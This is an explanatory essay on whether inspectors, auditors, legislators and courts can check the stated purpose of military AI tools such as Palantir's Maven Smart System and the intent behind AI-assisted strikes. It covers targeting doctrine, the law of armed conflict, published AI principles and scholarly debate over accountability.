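# Whether oversight bodies can see the intent behind military decisions made with AI

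## How AI enters military decisions, and who oversees them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them, and suggest which aircraft or gun should attack them. In most publicly known cases, a person still gives the order. Those responsible for checking such orders include lawyers on the commander's staff, inspectors, auditors, legislators, judges and, at the greatest distance, other governments. They may want to know the software's purpose, meaning what the organisation says it is for before using it. They may also want to know the intent behind a particular order, meaning what the person who gave it was trying to achieve and what that person knew or expected at the time. AI complicates both inquiries because software now does some of the sorting and judging that officers used to do aloud or on paper.

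### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system processes information and recommends options, such as targets, to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that diplomats and scholars have spent years on autonomous weapons while decision-support systems, which may well matter more, have spread with much less scrutiny.

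Autonomy in weapons is also older than the current wave of AI. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which date from the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator switched on that mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). They followed rules that engineers had written.

In practice, the two categories can differ very little. After conversations with the software company Palantir in May 2026, Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, described a set-up in which an operator approves a target and the software makes every remaining connection from sensor to weapon. Only the operator's approval separates this set-up from an autonomous weapon, so what the operator knows when giving it matters a great deal. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting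 Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that such tools merely assist. They argue that software that identifies and nominates targets can reduce or eliminate the human role in legally significant decisions.

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive does not specify what counts as appropriate. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

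### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone footage. According to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as space) now has it, and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

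Maven is mostly a map. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents. The command responsible for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its copy in 2024, and people in the industry say the number has since grown a good deal. Computer-vision models, programs that learn to recognise objects in pictures, scan satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Users can then compare the aircraft or launchers within reach, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

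A second layer consists of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They answer questions in ordinary English, read documents that users upload, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts draft possible courses of action. Until 2026 this layer used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. After a dispute over limits on its use, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their defence work, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it in Maven. An investigator who asks in 2027 what software helped plan a strike in March 2026 may therefore be asking about a model that is no longer in the system.

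### One target, from sensor to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the six phases of targeting in American doctrine: objectives, target development, analysis of weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. The first phase took place before the photograph, when the commander said what the campaign is meant to achieve and which kinds of target serve it.

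AI is first used to detect objects. Maven might draw a box around a vehicle and label it a missile launcher, and an analyst should then confirm or reject the label. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes with the detections already marked, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This helps because sensors have long collected far more than people could watch. One commercial satellite firm told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery. But people then mostly look at what the software has marked, so an analyst can catch a false label but is much less likely to notice an object it missed.

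The next step is target nomination, in which a person or a system proposes that forces consider a place, object or person for attack. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into Maven's targeting workflow with three mouse clicks. Under military doctrine, staff should also open an electronic target folder and fill it with intelligence, planning and legal information, including what the target does for the enemy and how attacking it would serve the commander's objectives.

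Intelligence agencies may now vet the target, which means checking that it is what the folder claims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this optional step for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or that may have both civilian and military uses, because the agencies could not vet every target. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. So the outside check most likely to catch a wrong label happens only when somebody already suspects the label might be wrong.

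Validation is the legal gate. A board asks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the law of armed conflict. Three rules of that law matter most:

- Distinction: forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. They may not aim at other civilians or at civilian objects.
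- Proportionality: forces may not attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: forces must do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

The words "expect", "anticipate" and "feasible" make the legal judgement depend on what the commander knew and could have found out. A civilian death therefore does not by itself prove a breach, and a strike may have been unlawful even if it harmed nobody. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

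Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. If it passes, a component of the force, such as the air component, proposes it as a target for a given period of attacks. It is then added to a ranked list that goes to the commander.

It is hard to establish how much AI does in these middle steps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that, in recent practice, officers did most of the work behind the ranked list for air strikes in Excel and PowerPoint, and had great trouble keeping the versions consistent. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI in the war with Iran to prioritise targets and to evaluate whether attacking them is legal. Both accounts could be true, since practice differs between headquarters and has changed quickly. But the public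 record is thinnest on the review steps, which an overseer would most want to see.

Next, planners match a weapon to the target. Maven uses AI to propose and rank the available aircraft or launchers, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and civilian property that each weapon would probably cause. The commander uses that estimate to apply the rule of proportionality, though doctrine forbids anyone to base the decision on the estimate alone. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the decision moves up to the defence secretary or the president.

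The commander then approves, changes or rejects the list, with a legal adviser available. For planned air strikes, the cycle takes about 72 hours. Targets found too late for that cycle go through what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls dynamic targeting, usually within the current day's operations and with far less time for each check. Once a human has approved an artillery strike, Maven can send the target data and the firing order directly to the Army's fire-control software. After a strike, analysts assess the damage, again using Maven's feeds, and their findings inform the next target list.

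CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up this process without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence supports only the claim about speed. In exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had used more than 2,000. This comparison measures output per person, not how often the targets were correct. An earlier commentary in Defense One (2026) took the opposite view, citing the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a sign that targets now arrive faster than people can validate them. One strike cannot establish that either, especially since AI's role in it was still unclear months later.

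### Why the software gives no reasons

Older military software was comparatively easy to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program applies a formula, so anyone who has the formula can repeat the calculation.

A neural network, the type of program behind both computer vision and language models, works differently. It turns an image into a long list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a score, such as 0.9 for "missile launcher". The weights are set by training rather than chosen one by one by a person. Training adjusts them slightly after each of a vast number of examples so that the scores move closer to the right answers. An engineer can print every weight and every multiplication, but the printout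 won't contain a reason that a lawyer would recognise, such as that the vehicle counted as a launcher because of its length, its wheels or the shadow beside it.

Large language models can give reasons for their answers on request, but this doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. They produce those reasons as they produce all their text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. The stated reason may match what drove the first answer, but nothing in the method guarantees it.

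Oversight is harder because the people using the software don't always check its output independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and time pressure and a good record on earlier recommendations both plausibly increase it. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly one every four minutes. That average overstates the time pressure, since many officers worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports Palantir's position that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Even if they do, that may tell an overseer little about how much thought went into each approval.

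### The overseers

An oversight body is an institution outside the deciding unit with authority to check it. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 moved "oversight" of the Maven system to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, but that office develops algorithms for Maven and promotes its use, so the memo assigned programme management rather than oversight in this sense. The list below gives the people and institutions that can check a strike, starting with those closest to the decision. Those further down tend to have more independence and less access.

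1. The commander may ask the staff anything before approving a strike, and the legal adviser may ask whether the target, the weapon and the expected harm satisfy the law and the rules of engagement. Both belong to the deciding unit, so they are a first check and not an oversight body.
2. An inspector general, a watchdog within the defence department but outside the operational chain of command, may demand the department's records and question its staff, though in the United States the defence secretary can block some inquiries on national-security grounds.
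3. An audit office may ask whether a programme works and whether the money was well spent. The US Government Accountability Office, which serves Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the wider command network that Maven now supports.
4. A legislature may summon officials, demand documents and withhold funds. Some Democrats in Congress have used that position to ask whether AI contributed to the school strike.
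5. A court may ask what an accused person did, knew and meant, if a prosecutor brings a case. American civilian courts have mostly declined to review decisions about whom to target abroad.
6. International investigators, such as a United Nations inquiry or the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, may ask whether a strike broke the law of armed conflict, within the limits of their mandate or jurisdiction. For evidence from inside a military they depend largely on the state concerned.
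7. Other states may ask for an explanation and protest if they do not get one, but no treaty entitles them to inspect another country's targeting software.

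## What it means for a purpose to be monitorable

Suppose a command says it uses Maven to find missile launchers. The software flags a launcher beside a warehouse, and an officer approves the strike mainly because he wants the warehouse gone and knows the blast will destroy it. An inspector who compared the flag with the command's statement would find nothing wrong, because the command used the software for its stated purpose, but the comparison would not reveal the officer's intent. Conversely, an officer who uses the same software to look for buses so that stranded civilians can leave a town means well but is using it outside its stated purpose.

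An overseer can compare conduct with its purpose because somebody wrote the purpose down. There is no such record of intent, so an investigator has to infer it from what the person did, said and had on the screen.

If purpose is defined by what an organisation says beforehand, then software that a ministry announces for finding launchers has that purpose, even if the ministry privately wants it for following dissidents. This is odd, but it makes an overseer's job easier, because she only has to find out whether anybody used the software to follow dissidents, not what the ministry secretly wanted.

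Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, give two reasons to judge an AI system by its purpose rather than by what it can do. The first is that AI is malleable. People can easily turn a system built for one function to another, and the ethical problems depend more on that later use than on the design. The second is that purposes in defence are easy to identify and change slowly. They sort these purposes into support (logistics, back-office work, network security), hostile action without physical force (mostly cyber operations) and hostile action with physical force, which runs from identifying targets to autonomous weapons. The first reason is stronger. The categories last because they are broad, and hardly anything an officer does with a targeting system in wartime would fall outside "hostile action with physical force".

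### A working definition

None of the published principles compared below defines a monitorable purpose, so the definition used here is home-made. A use of AI is monitorable in principle if:

1. the organisation stated the purpose before the use began;
2. the statement is specific enough that some observation would contradict it; and
3. that observation would leave evidence, or the organisation could arrange for it to do so.

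An organisation has to state the purpose of its software before using it, because otherwise it can fit the purpose to the result. If software meant to find launchers flagged a school bus, the command could then announce that the software "detects vehicles of possible interest", and the flag would no longer count as a mistake. Organisations also change their purposes for good reasons, so each version of the statement needs a date. The statement can be classified if its date is reliable and the overseer may read it.

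A statement of purpose must be specific enough that some possible use of the system would contradict it. Karl Popper set a similar test for scientific theories, since a claim that fits every possible observation conveys no information. For example, an army might state that a system "supports force protection", where "force protection" is the military term for keeping one's own troops and bases safe. The army could use the system to watch a perimeter fence, strike a launcher 300 kilometres away or read the phone messages of a whole village, and argue each time that its troops were safer for it. An inspector with every log the system produced would still find no use that contradicted the statement, so more access wouldn't help her.

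A second invented statement is that the system "flags vehicles of these classes in this area for review by a named officer", with a list of classes and a map attached. Many observations would contradict this one. The system might flag a building, or a vehicle five kilometres outside the boundary. A flag might reach a gun crew before the officer opened it, or somebody else might review it. Each of these would leave evidence if the system stored the class, coordinates, time and user for every flag.

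The word "review" in that statement is too vague. A log can show that the named officer opened a flag and pressed "approve" four seconds later, but people could still dispute whether that was a review. A careful drafter would list what the officer must look at, such as the original image and the no-strike list, because opening those files also leaves a record.

The statement also doesn't cover what happens after the review. The officer could pass the flags to an artillery battery or to a traffic planner without contradicting it. So an organisation can meet all three conditions without saying how it will use the results, which is the part that matters most. A monitorable purpose can also be unlawful. "Flags every man of fighting age in this district for attack" is easy to monitor, but attacking people on that basis would be a crime. The definition ensures only that an overseer with full access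 could tell whether the organisation did what it said it would do.

A use is monitorable in practice when overseers have the access, time and skill to obtain the evidence and read it. They seldom have full access, and they can lack the time or skill too, even when the purpose is clear. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, notes that small systems at the front have tight limits on weight and power, so their designers may have to choose between limiting data storage and being able to review a mission afterwards. If a drone overwrites its memory on every flight, its use is monitorable in principle, because a bigger memory could have kept the evidence, but inspectors will not be able to check it.

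### Neighbouring terms

Official documents use half a dozen other terms in this area, often interchangeably. In practice, a force can achieve one of the properties these terms describe without achieving the others, and without making any progress on monitorability.

Transparency means that information about a system and its use is available to a named audience. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, separates internal transparency, where a force's own operators know how a system works, from external transparency towards allies, other states or the public. She finds armed forces much more willing to commit to internal transparency. Neither kind guarantees monitorability. An army could publish its supplier, test scores and user manual, but give the purpose only as "supports force protection". Another army could keep a system's existence secret while its inspector general holds a precise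 statement of purpose and a complete log. Only the second army's use would be monitorable, even though the public would know far more about the first army's system.

Explainability and interpretability concern how a system reaches its outputs. In Marijan's account, interpretability means that the people operating a system understand how the model functions and the reasoning behind certain decisions, while explainability means a sufficient technical understanding of how it arrives at them, without following every calculation. The difference is slight, and other writers draw it differently. Monitoring a purpose often doesn't depend on either property. Anyone can follow the formula in a program that calculates an aircraft's range, but the formula doesn't show whether a planner used the program for a rescue or a raid. And anyone with a map can see that a truck flagged by a neural network was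 outside the permitted area, even if nobody can explain why the network flagged it.

Some stated purposes concern the grounds for a flag, such as "flags vehicles by their shape and never by the ethnicity of the district". An overseer can't check such a purpose from the coordinates of the flagged vehicles alone. She would need an explanation that names the factors that actually produced the output, or at least a long series of controlled tests.

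Traceability is the ability to link an outcome back to the data, software version, settings and people that produced it. An investigator might trace a strike to one satellite image, one version of a model and one analyst's login, but find that nobody had written down what the system was for. She would then have no stated purpose to compare its use with. Taddeo and colleagues criticise traceability for a different reason. They regard it as a remedy for opaque technology and not a solution, since following the steps that led to a mistake doesn't by itself settle who was responsible or let anyone spot the source of the mistake promptly.

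Auditability is the concept closest to monitorability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as the capacity of a system, including the processes behind it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. They say this depends on things such as documentation and access to logs. Their definition doesn't limit what the standards cover. As an example, they cite an audit of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend, and credit the news organisation ProPublica, which carried it out, with revealing racial bias. That audit tested fairness. Checking whether courts used the scores only for the decisions they had announced would have required a separate inquiry with different evidence. A military system could likewise pass audits of its security,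 accuracy and paperwork even if its purpose was too vague to audit.

Human control doesn't ensure that a system is used for its stated purpose, though it is probably the most tempting substitute for monitorability, because a person who approves every strike looks like a safeguard against everything. If the named officer reviews each flag carefully but uses them all to arrest smugglers, a human is fully in control and the system is still being used outside its purpose. The Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode is close to the opposite case. No human decides on each shot, but a radar recording could contradict the stated purpose, "engages incoming missiles in this sector". Monitorability doesn't make such a weapon acceptable. People who think a human should decide on every use of force will object just as strongly even with a perfect recording.

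### What published principles require

Governments, advisers and scholars have written many principles for military AI, and most contain some of these words. For monitoring, it matters whether a text requires a purpose that somebody could check, and who would do the checking.

*AI Principles*, which the US Defense Innovation Board proposed after a 15-month study, used "traceable" to mean that "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the Department of Defense's AI. The department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" in the version it adopted. That phrase can include commanders and lawyers as well as engineers, but the department decides who is relevant, and the phrase doesn't mention an outside body. Both versions require methodologies, data sources and design documents to be auditable. These would show an auditor how people built a system, but not what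 anybody later did with it.

Purpose appears under a different heading, "reliable". The board wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the adopted wording in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* is "explicit, well-defined uses". This wording requires specificity, and "supports force protection" would probably be too vague. But the principle pairs those uses with testing, which shows whether a system works within its defined use and not whether people kept to that use.

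The board's supporting document is far more detailed than the principles and covers the records of purpose that they lack. In it, the board suggested that for some systems the department may need "records of use and for what purpose", to limit the harm from off-label use (a term from medicine, where doctors prescribe a drug for something the regulator never approved it for). The board also recommended datasheets listing a dataset's potential uses, including off-label ones. Together with "well-defined uses", such records would meet most of the working definition. But the board only advised these measures, qualifying the call for records with "some" and "may", and the adopted principle includes neither records nor datasheets. The board also conceded that defining a domain of use can be "incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning after deployment.

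It is unclear how much force even the adopted text still has. A section of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets out to clarify "responsible AI" and rejects "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism".

NATO's principle of "explainability and traceability", from the strategy the alliance adopted in 2021, requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with verification and validation at NATO or national level. Someone therefore has to check the application, though a government may be checking itself, and the check doesn't cover the purpose of using it. The blueprint from the 2024 summit on responsible AI in the military domain, REAIM (2024), is looser. Under it, "relevant personnel" should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" outputs. Trust is a strange requirement, since an overseer's job is to find out whether it is deserved. The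 blueprint includes "robust national oversight mechanisms" only as something that participants commit to discussing further.

*The UK's AI Principles* lists the British defence ministry's five principles as human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. None of those headings is about purpose, but a project team can interpret them to cover it. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe a British university project to build a drone that helps medics find and sort the wounded. The team took responsibility and understanding to include setting out acceptable uses and building in safeguards against mission drift, the gradual spread of a system into jobs nobody announced for it. That was the team's own choice, and a less scrupulous team could probably claim to follow the same five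 principles without writing down any acceptable uses.

The Defense AI and Arms Control Network, an expert network in China, has published draft *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* that begin with purpose. The first item is that military AI should serve national defence and that its application to aggression "should be opposed". This is clear enough as a moral position, but monitoring it runs into the same problem as monitoring "supports force protection", because governments nearly always describe their own wars as defensive. Later items would make AI decisions explainable "to humans" and set up mechanisms for tracing responsibility, but the network doesn't say who would operate them, and the draft shows no sign of government endorsement.

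Taddeo and colleagues come closest to the working definition with a principle they call "justified and overridable uses". For each context of deployment, an organisation must weigh the ethical risks and benefits before it hands a task to AI. It must then keep monitoring the results and be able to reverse the decision quickly. They don't explicitly ask for a written purpose, but it's hard to see how anyone could weigh the benefits of a use without first saying what the use is. They are also unusually specific about who should do the checking. Independent bodies should scrutinise the companies that supply the technology, in private if security demands it, and should answer to the public for their assessments. A later article, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024), gives the job of interpreting such principles to an independent ethics board with members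 from several interested groups.

However, the 2021 principles exclude the use of AI in combat, which was left for a second stage of the research. So for targeting, none of these texts combines a specific purpose stated in advance with lasting evidence and an outside reader. A force could adopt all of them and still describe a targeting system's purpose to its inspector general as broadly as "supports force protection."

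### Hard cases

The British triage drone is a good test case because its makers worry about this problem. It uses thermal and visual cameras to find injured soldiers, estimates their vital signs, and sends this data and their location to a medic, who decides whom to treat first. Lee and colleagues point out that the same sensors and algorithms could support surveillance or targeting. For example, a program that finds a person lying still in a field for a medic could also do so for a mortar crew.

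Nobody could tell the two uses apart by inspecting the program, since the weights would be identical. The definition therefore applies to a use and not to software. The purpose of the rescue use might be "sends the position and vital signs of casualties to medical staff and to no other recipient". If the drone sent a message to a fire-control computer, a record of transmissions would show that it had contradicted this purpose. This matters because under the Geneva Conventions a medical unit can lose its legal protection if its own side uses it for acts harmful to the enemy.

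Still, a transmission record covers only transmissions. If an officer reads the position over the medic's shoulder and radios it to the mortar crew, the drone's records won't show it. The Defense Innovation Board borrowed a term from software engineering for part of this problem, "undeclared consumers", which means unlisted systems that use another system's output. A network administrator can search for those systems, but an officer who looks at a screen and radios what he sees is harder to find. An investigator would have to start with the mortar crew and ask where its coordinates came from.

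Monitoring alone also doesn't keep a system to its original purpose. Lee and colleagues cite Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which was first used to inspect hazardous places and ended up on routine police patrols. People could see this change, but it went ahead anyway. Lee and colleagues blame the lack of built-in limits, such as software that would confine the robot to hazardous zones.

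The purpose of a general-purpose language model is harder to monitor, because the model has no particular task to depart from. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued its new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Defense One (2026), the strategy requires officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which rules out the kind of limit the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over.

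"Any lawful use" is a better statement of purpose than "supports force protection", since an unlawful use would contradict it. But no log entry can settle whether an attack was lawful, because that depends on what the commander expected and could have found out. An overseer would have to complete the whole legal inquiry to learn whether the use had kept to its purpose, so the stated purpose would add nothing to the legal test.

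The contract can stay broad if each deployment has its own stated purpose. A headquarters might write that the model "summarises uploaded intelligence reports for the planning staff and does not propose targets". A stored answer that ranked buildings for attack would directly contradict this. Many exchanges would be harder to judge. For example, a user might ask which buildings within five kilometres of a river have flat roofs and large car parks. The user could be planning a helicopter evacuation or choosing what to bomb, and the stored text would be the same in both cases.

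The board's idea of recording the purpose of each use would help, though less than one might hope. Users in a hurry will pick the first item on a menu or type "planning" every time, which is the same problem as "supports force protection" on a smaller scale. A false entry would still be useful to an investigator, who could ask an officer why they chose "evacuation" an hour before the building blew up.

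The purpose of a deception operation can be monitorable even though the operation is meant to mislead. Suppose an army uses AI to generate radio traffic that imitates a nonexistent brigade, and in public it either lies about the operation or says nothing. The classified order could still read: "simulates the radio traffic of one brigade in this valley until the end of the month, for interception by enemy forces, with no release to news media". If the fake brigade turned up in a press briefing, or was still transmitting a month later, the army would have broken its own order. An inspector general with a dated copy of that order could find the breach in the army's transmission records and press files without the enemy learning about the operation. Whether to keep a purpose secret from overseers is a separate decision from whether to keep it secret from an enemy, although the same classification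 stamp often does both.

The danger is that an inspector may receive a cover story instead of the real order, since staff who write cover stories for a living can write one for her too. She would then check the operation against a false account of its purpose, and she would find out only if the operation did something the cover story ruled out. A competent writer will have kept the story vague to make that less likely.

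## The case for requiring monitorability, and the objections

Writing precise purposes and keeping evidence takes work, and a good cover story can still fool the inspector who reads them. Anyone who wants to require this of armed forces therefore has to say why it's worth the effort. Lawyers, campaigners and scholars of national security have each supplied parts of an argument, which fit together like this:

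1. Whether an attack was lawful depends on what the person who decided on it knew and intended at the time, and not on the result alone.
2. Anyone who checks the attack therefore needs evidence of that knowledge and intent.
3. AI moves part of the reasoning into software that gives no reasons, inside institutions that already classify their decisions.
4. Force that nobody outside the institution can check is not accountable.
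5. Armed forces should therefore field only those uses of AI that an overseer could check in principle.

The last item is a rule, so it follows from the others only if one adds the premise that armed forces should not use force unless someone can hold them to account for it. Few governments would publicly deny this premise, so critics mostly dispute the listed steps instead.

### Why lawyers look at the decision

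After a strike, the public usually sees little beyond pictures of rubble and casualties. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Geoffrey Corn (2024) calls verdicts based only on such pictures "effects-based condemnations". (Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, is not the Gary Corn whom Lyngaas quotes.) Pictures don't show why the commander attacked, what he believed about the enemy, why he chose that weapon or what else he could have done. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on these things.

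Suppose a commander has good intelligence that a warehouse holds missiles and no civilians, but his attack kills a family sheltering in the basement. He may have done nothing unlawful. If another commander orders his artillery to fire at a market full of shoppers, he has committed a war crime even if every shell lands in an empty field and hurts nobody.

The statute of the International Criminal Court supports this odd-looking result. As Corn points out, the crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack at them, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was hit. The crime of "excessive incidental death, injury, or damage," despite its name, consists of launching an attack while knowing that the harm would be clearly excessive.

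Corn defends this focus by arguing that commanders control their decisions but often not the outcomes. Nobody in a war has perfect information, so a rule that punished every wrong result would demand the impossible. It would also reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, since any civilian death would put the attacker in the wrong. The law therefore requires only that commanders act reasonably, though a criminal conviction usually takes more than proof of an unreasonable decision.

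The results of an attack still count as evidence of intent. If an attack kills civilians in a place with no sign of military value, and nothing points to an honest mistake, a court may reasonably conclude that the commander meant to kill them. Proportionality is harder to judge from results, because the court must also know what the commander expected to gain. Corn expects clear cases to be rare. His example of one is a commander who attacks an enemy field kitchen knowing that it is in an elementary school full of children.

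Even a written order may not settle what its author meant. When General Ante Gotovina stood trial at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, prosecutors produced an order he had given his artillery commander to attack the city of Knin. A whole city isn't a lawful target, so the order looked like nearly conclusive evidence of unlawful intent. The artillery commander explained that the force had already picked out military targets in Knin, and that he took the order to mean those targets. A click on "approve" in a targeting program contains even less information about intent than Gotovina's order did, so an investigator would depend even more on the surrounding circumstances.

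For evidence of those circumstances, Corn would look at what the commander knew about the enemy, the precautions he took in this and other operations, and how he responded to earlier reports of violations. Much of this evidence comes from people and documents rather than targeting software. A commander who had ignored five complaints about a faulty data feed would struggle to claim that a sixth surprised him, whatever the software had stored. A checker therefore does need evidence of what the commander knew and wanted, but the software need not be the only source or even the main one.

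### Testing behaviour instead of intent

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that oversight of military AI should be based on a system's technical behaviour rather than on "system intent". They use the phrase to mean what a system's makers designed it to do, not what a commander was trying to achieve, but much of their argument also applies to commanders' intent.

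They would apply extra oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function and whose machine learning contributes, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force. These criteria apply whether or not a human supervises, so they can cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Overseers would test these systems under stress and in unfamiliar surroundings, and keep monitoring them after deployment.

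Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in the desert. An inquiry into intent could miss this fault entirely because everyone involved had acted honestly, but a week of desert tests would probably expose it. They also rank real-world performance above interpretability, because researchers still lack good common standards for interpreting complex models.

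In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) reaches a similar view by considering what soldiers need to know. Soldiers who fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radio signals of radar stations, need to know when it will and won't work, but not why. In his account, explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems or repair them after strange behaviour. Explanations could even do harm by giving users the impression that a system they can understand seldom goes wrong.

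An inquiry into intent also gives people a reason not to find things out. If a commander never asks for a system's error rate, a prosecutor can't prove that he knew it. The duty to take feasible precautions limits this excuse. Testing the system, by contrast, measures the error rate whether or not anyone wanted to know it.

The second premise is therefore too broad. An audit office can find out whether a targeting system works without learning anything about anyone's intent, and may prevent more deaths that way than a court could. But tests can't replace evidence of intent when the question is whether a particular strike was lawful. In the earlier example, an officer approves a strike on a launcher mainly because he wants the warehouse beside it gone. The software would pass any test of its behaviour, because the launcher it found is real.

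Wood assumes that the people who build and deploy military AI are at least trying to follow the law. That's reasonable in an article about design, but overseers exist partly because some people don't try. Wood also expects explanations to help engineers, and an investigator who wants to know why software marked the wrong building is doing much the same job as those engineers.

### The double black box

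AI and official secrecy can both hide the reasoning behind a strike from investigators. Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, calls this combination a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes the outer box as national-security decision-making. Officials classify what they do, the congressional committees that oversee them have few staff and limited expertise, and the courts largely defer to the government. The inner box is the AI, whose recommendations even its users and programmers often can't explain.

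*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book in which Deeks develops the idea of the double black box and proposes new laws. It describes how a double black box would hamper government lawyers and legislators. A lawyer who has to judge whether an AI-supported operation is legal may be unable to trace the data behind the model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. This last problem is probably the worst, because a committee that doesn't know AI was involved won't ask for the logs.

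Deeks argues in Just Security that secrecy makes sloppiness and groupthink easier, and that officials have the same biases as everyone else but fewer outsiders to correct them. She isn't accusing officials of bad faith.

Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems need different remedies. An inspector with the right clearance can read a classified file, but clearance won't help her understand why a neural network marked a building. Secrecy alone can therefore stop overseers from checking a use of AI in practice, but it can't make that use unmonitorable in principle. Secrecy also kept overseers from checking military decisions long before anyone used AI.

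AI can also leave more evidence than it removes. Software can store every image, score and click, whereas the reasoning of officers arguing over a paper map is lost unless somebody takes notes. The third premise is right that AI hides some of the reasons, but investigators won't necessarily have less evidence overall.

### Human commanders are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a commander's reasons directly either. An investigator can ask him, but he may lie, misremember or sincerely give a reason that had little to do with what he did. If opacity disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify human officers as well as AI systems.

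This extends a case that Kevin Jon Heller (2023) makes for autonomous weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller, an international lawyer who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and does what he decided to do, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He expects machines to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, and he considers the worry about accountability overstated. Even now, nobody commits a crime when a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier fires on a vehicle that he mistakes for an enemy tank. In his view, a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists.

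Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the comparison between humans and machines. Most armed forces plan to combine the two rather than replace one with the other, and the errors of such a combination are hard to assign to either. People choose and label the training data, and the resulting software influences what other people decide. Good statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so she doubts that anyone can say whether machines make fewer. She accepts that there is already a gap in accountability, but not that it's inevitable. She argues that lawmakers and courts could narrow it, and that the arrival of AI is a reason to try.

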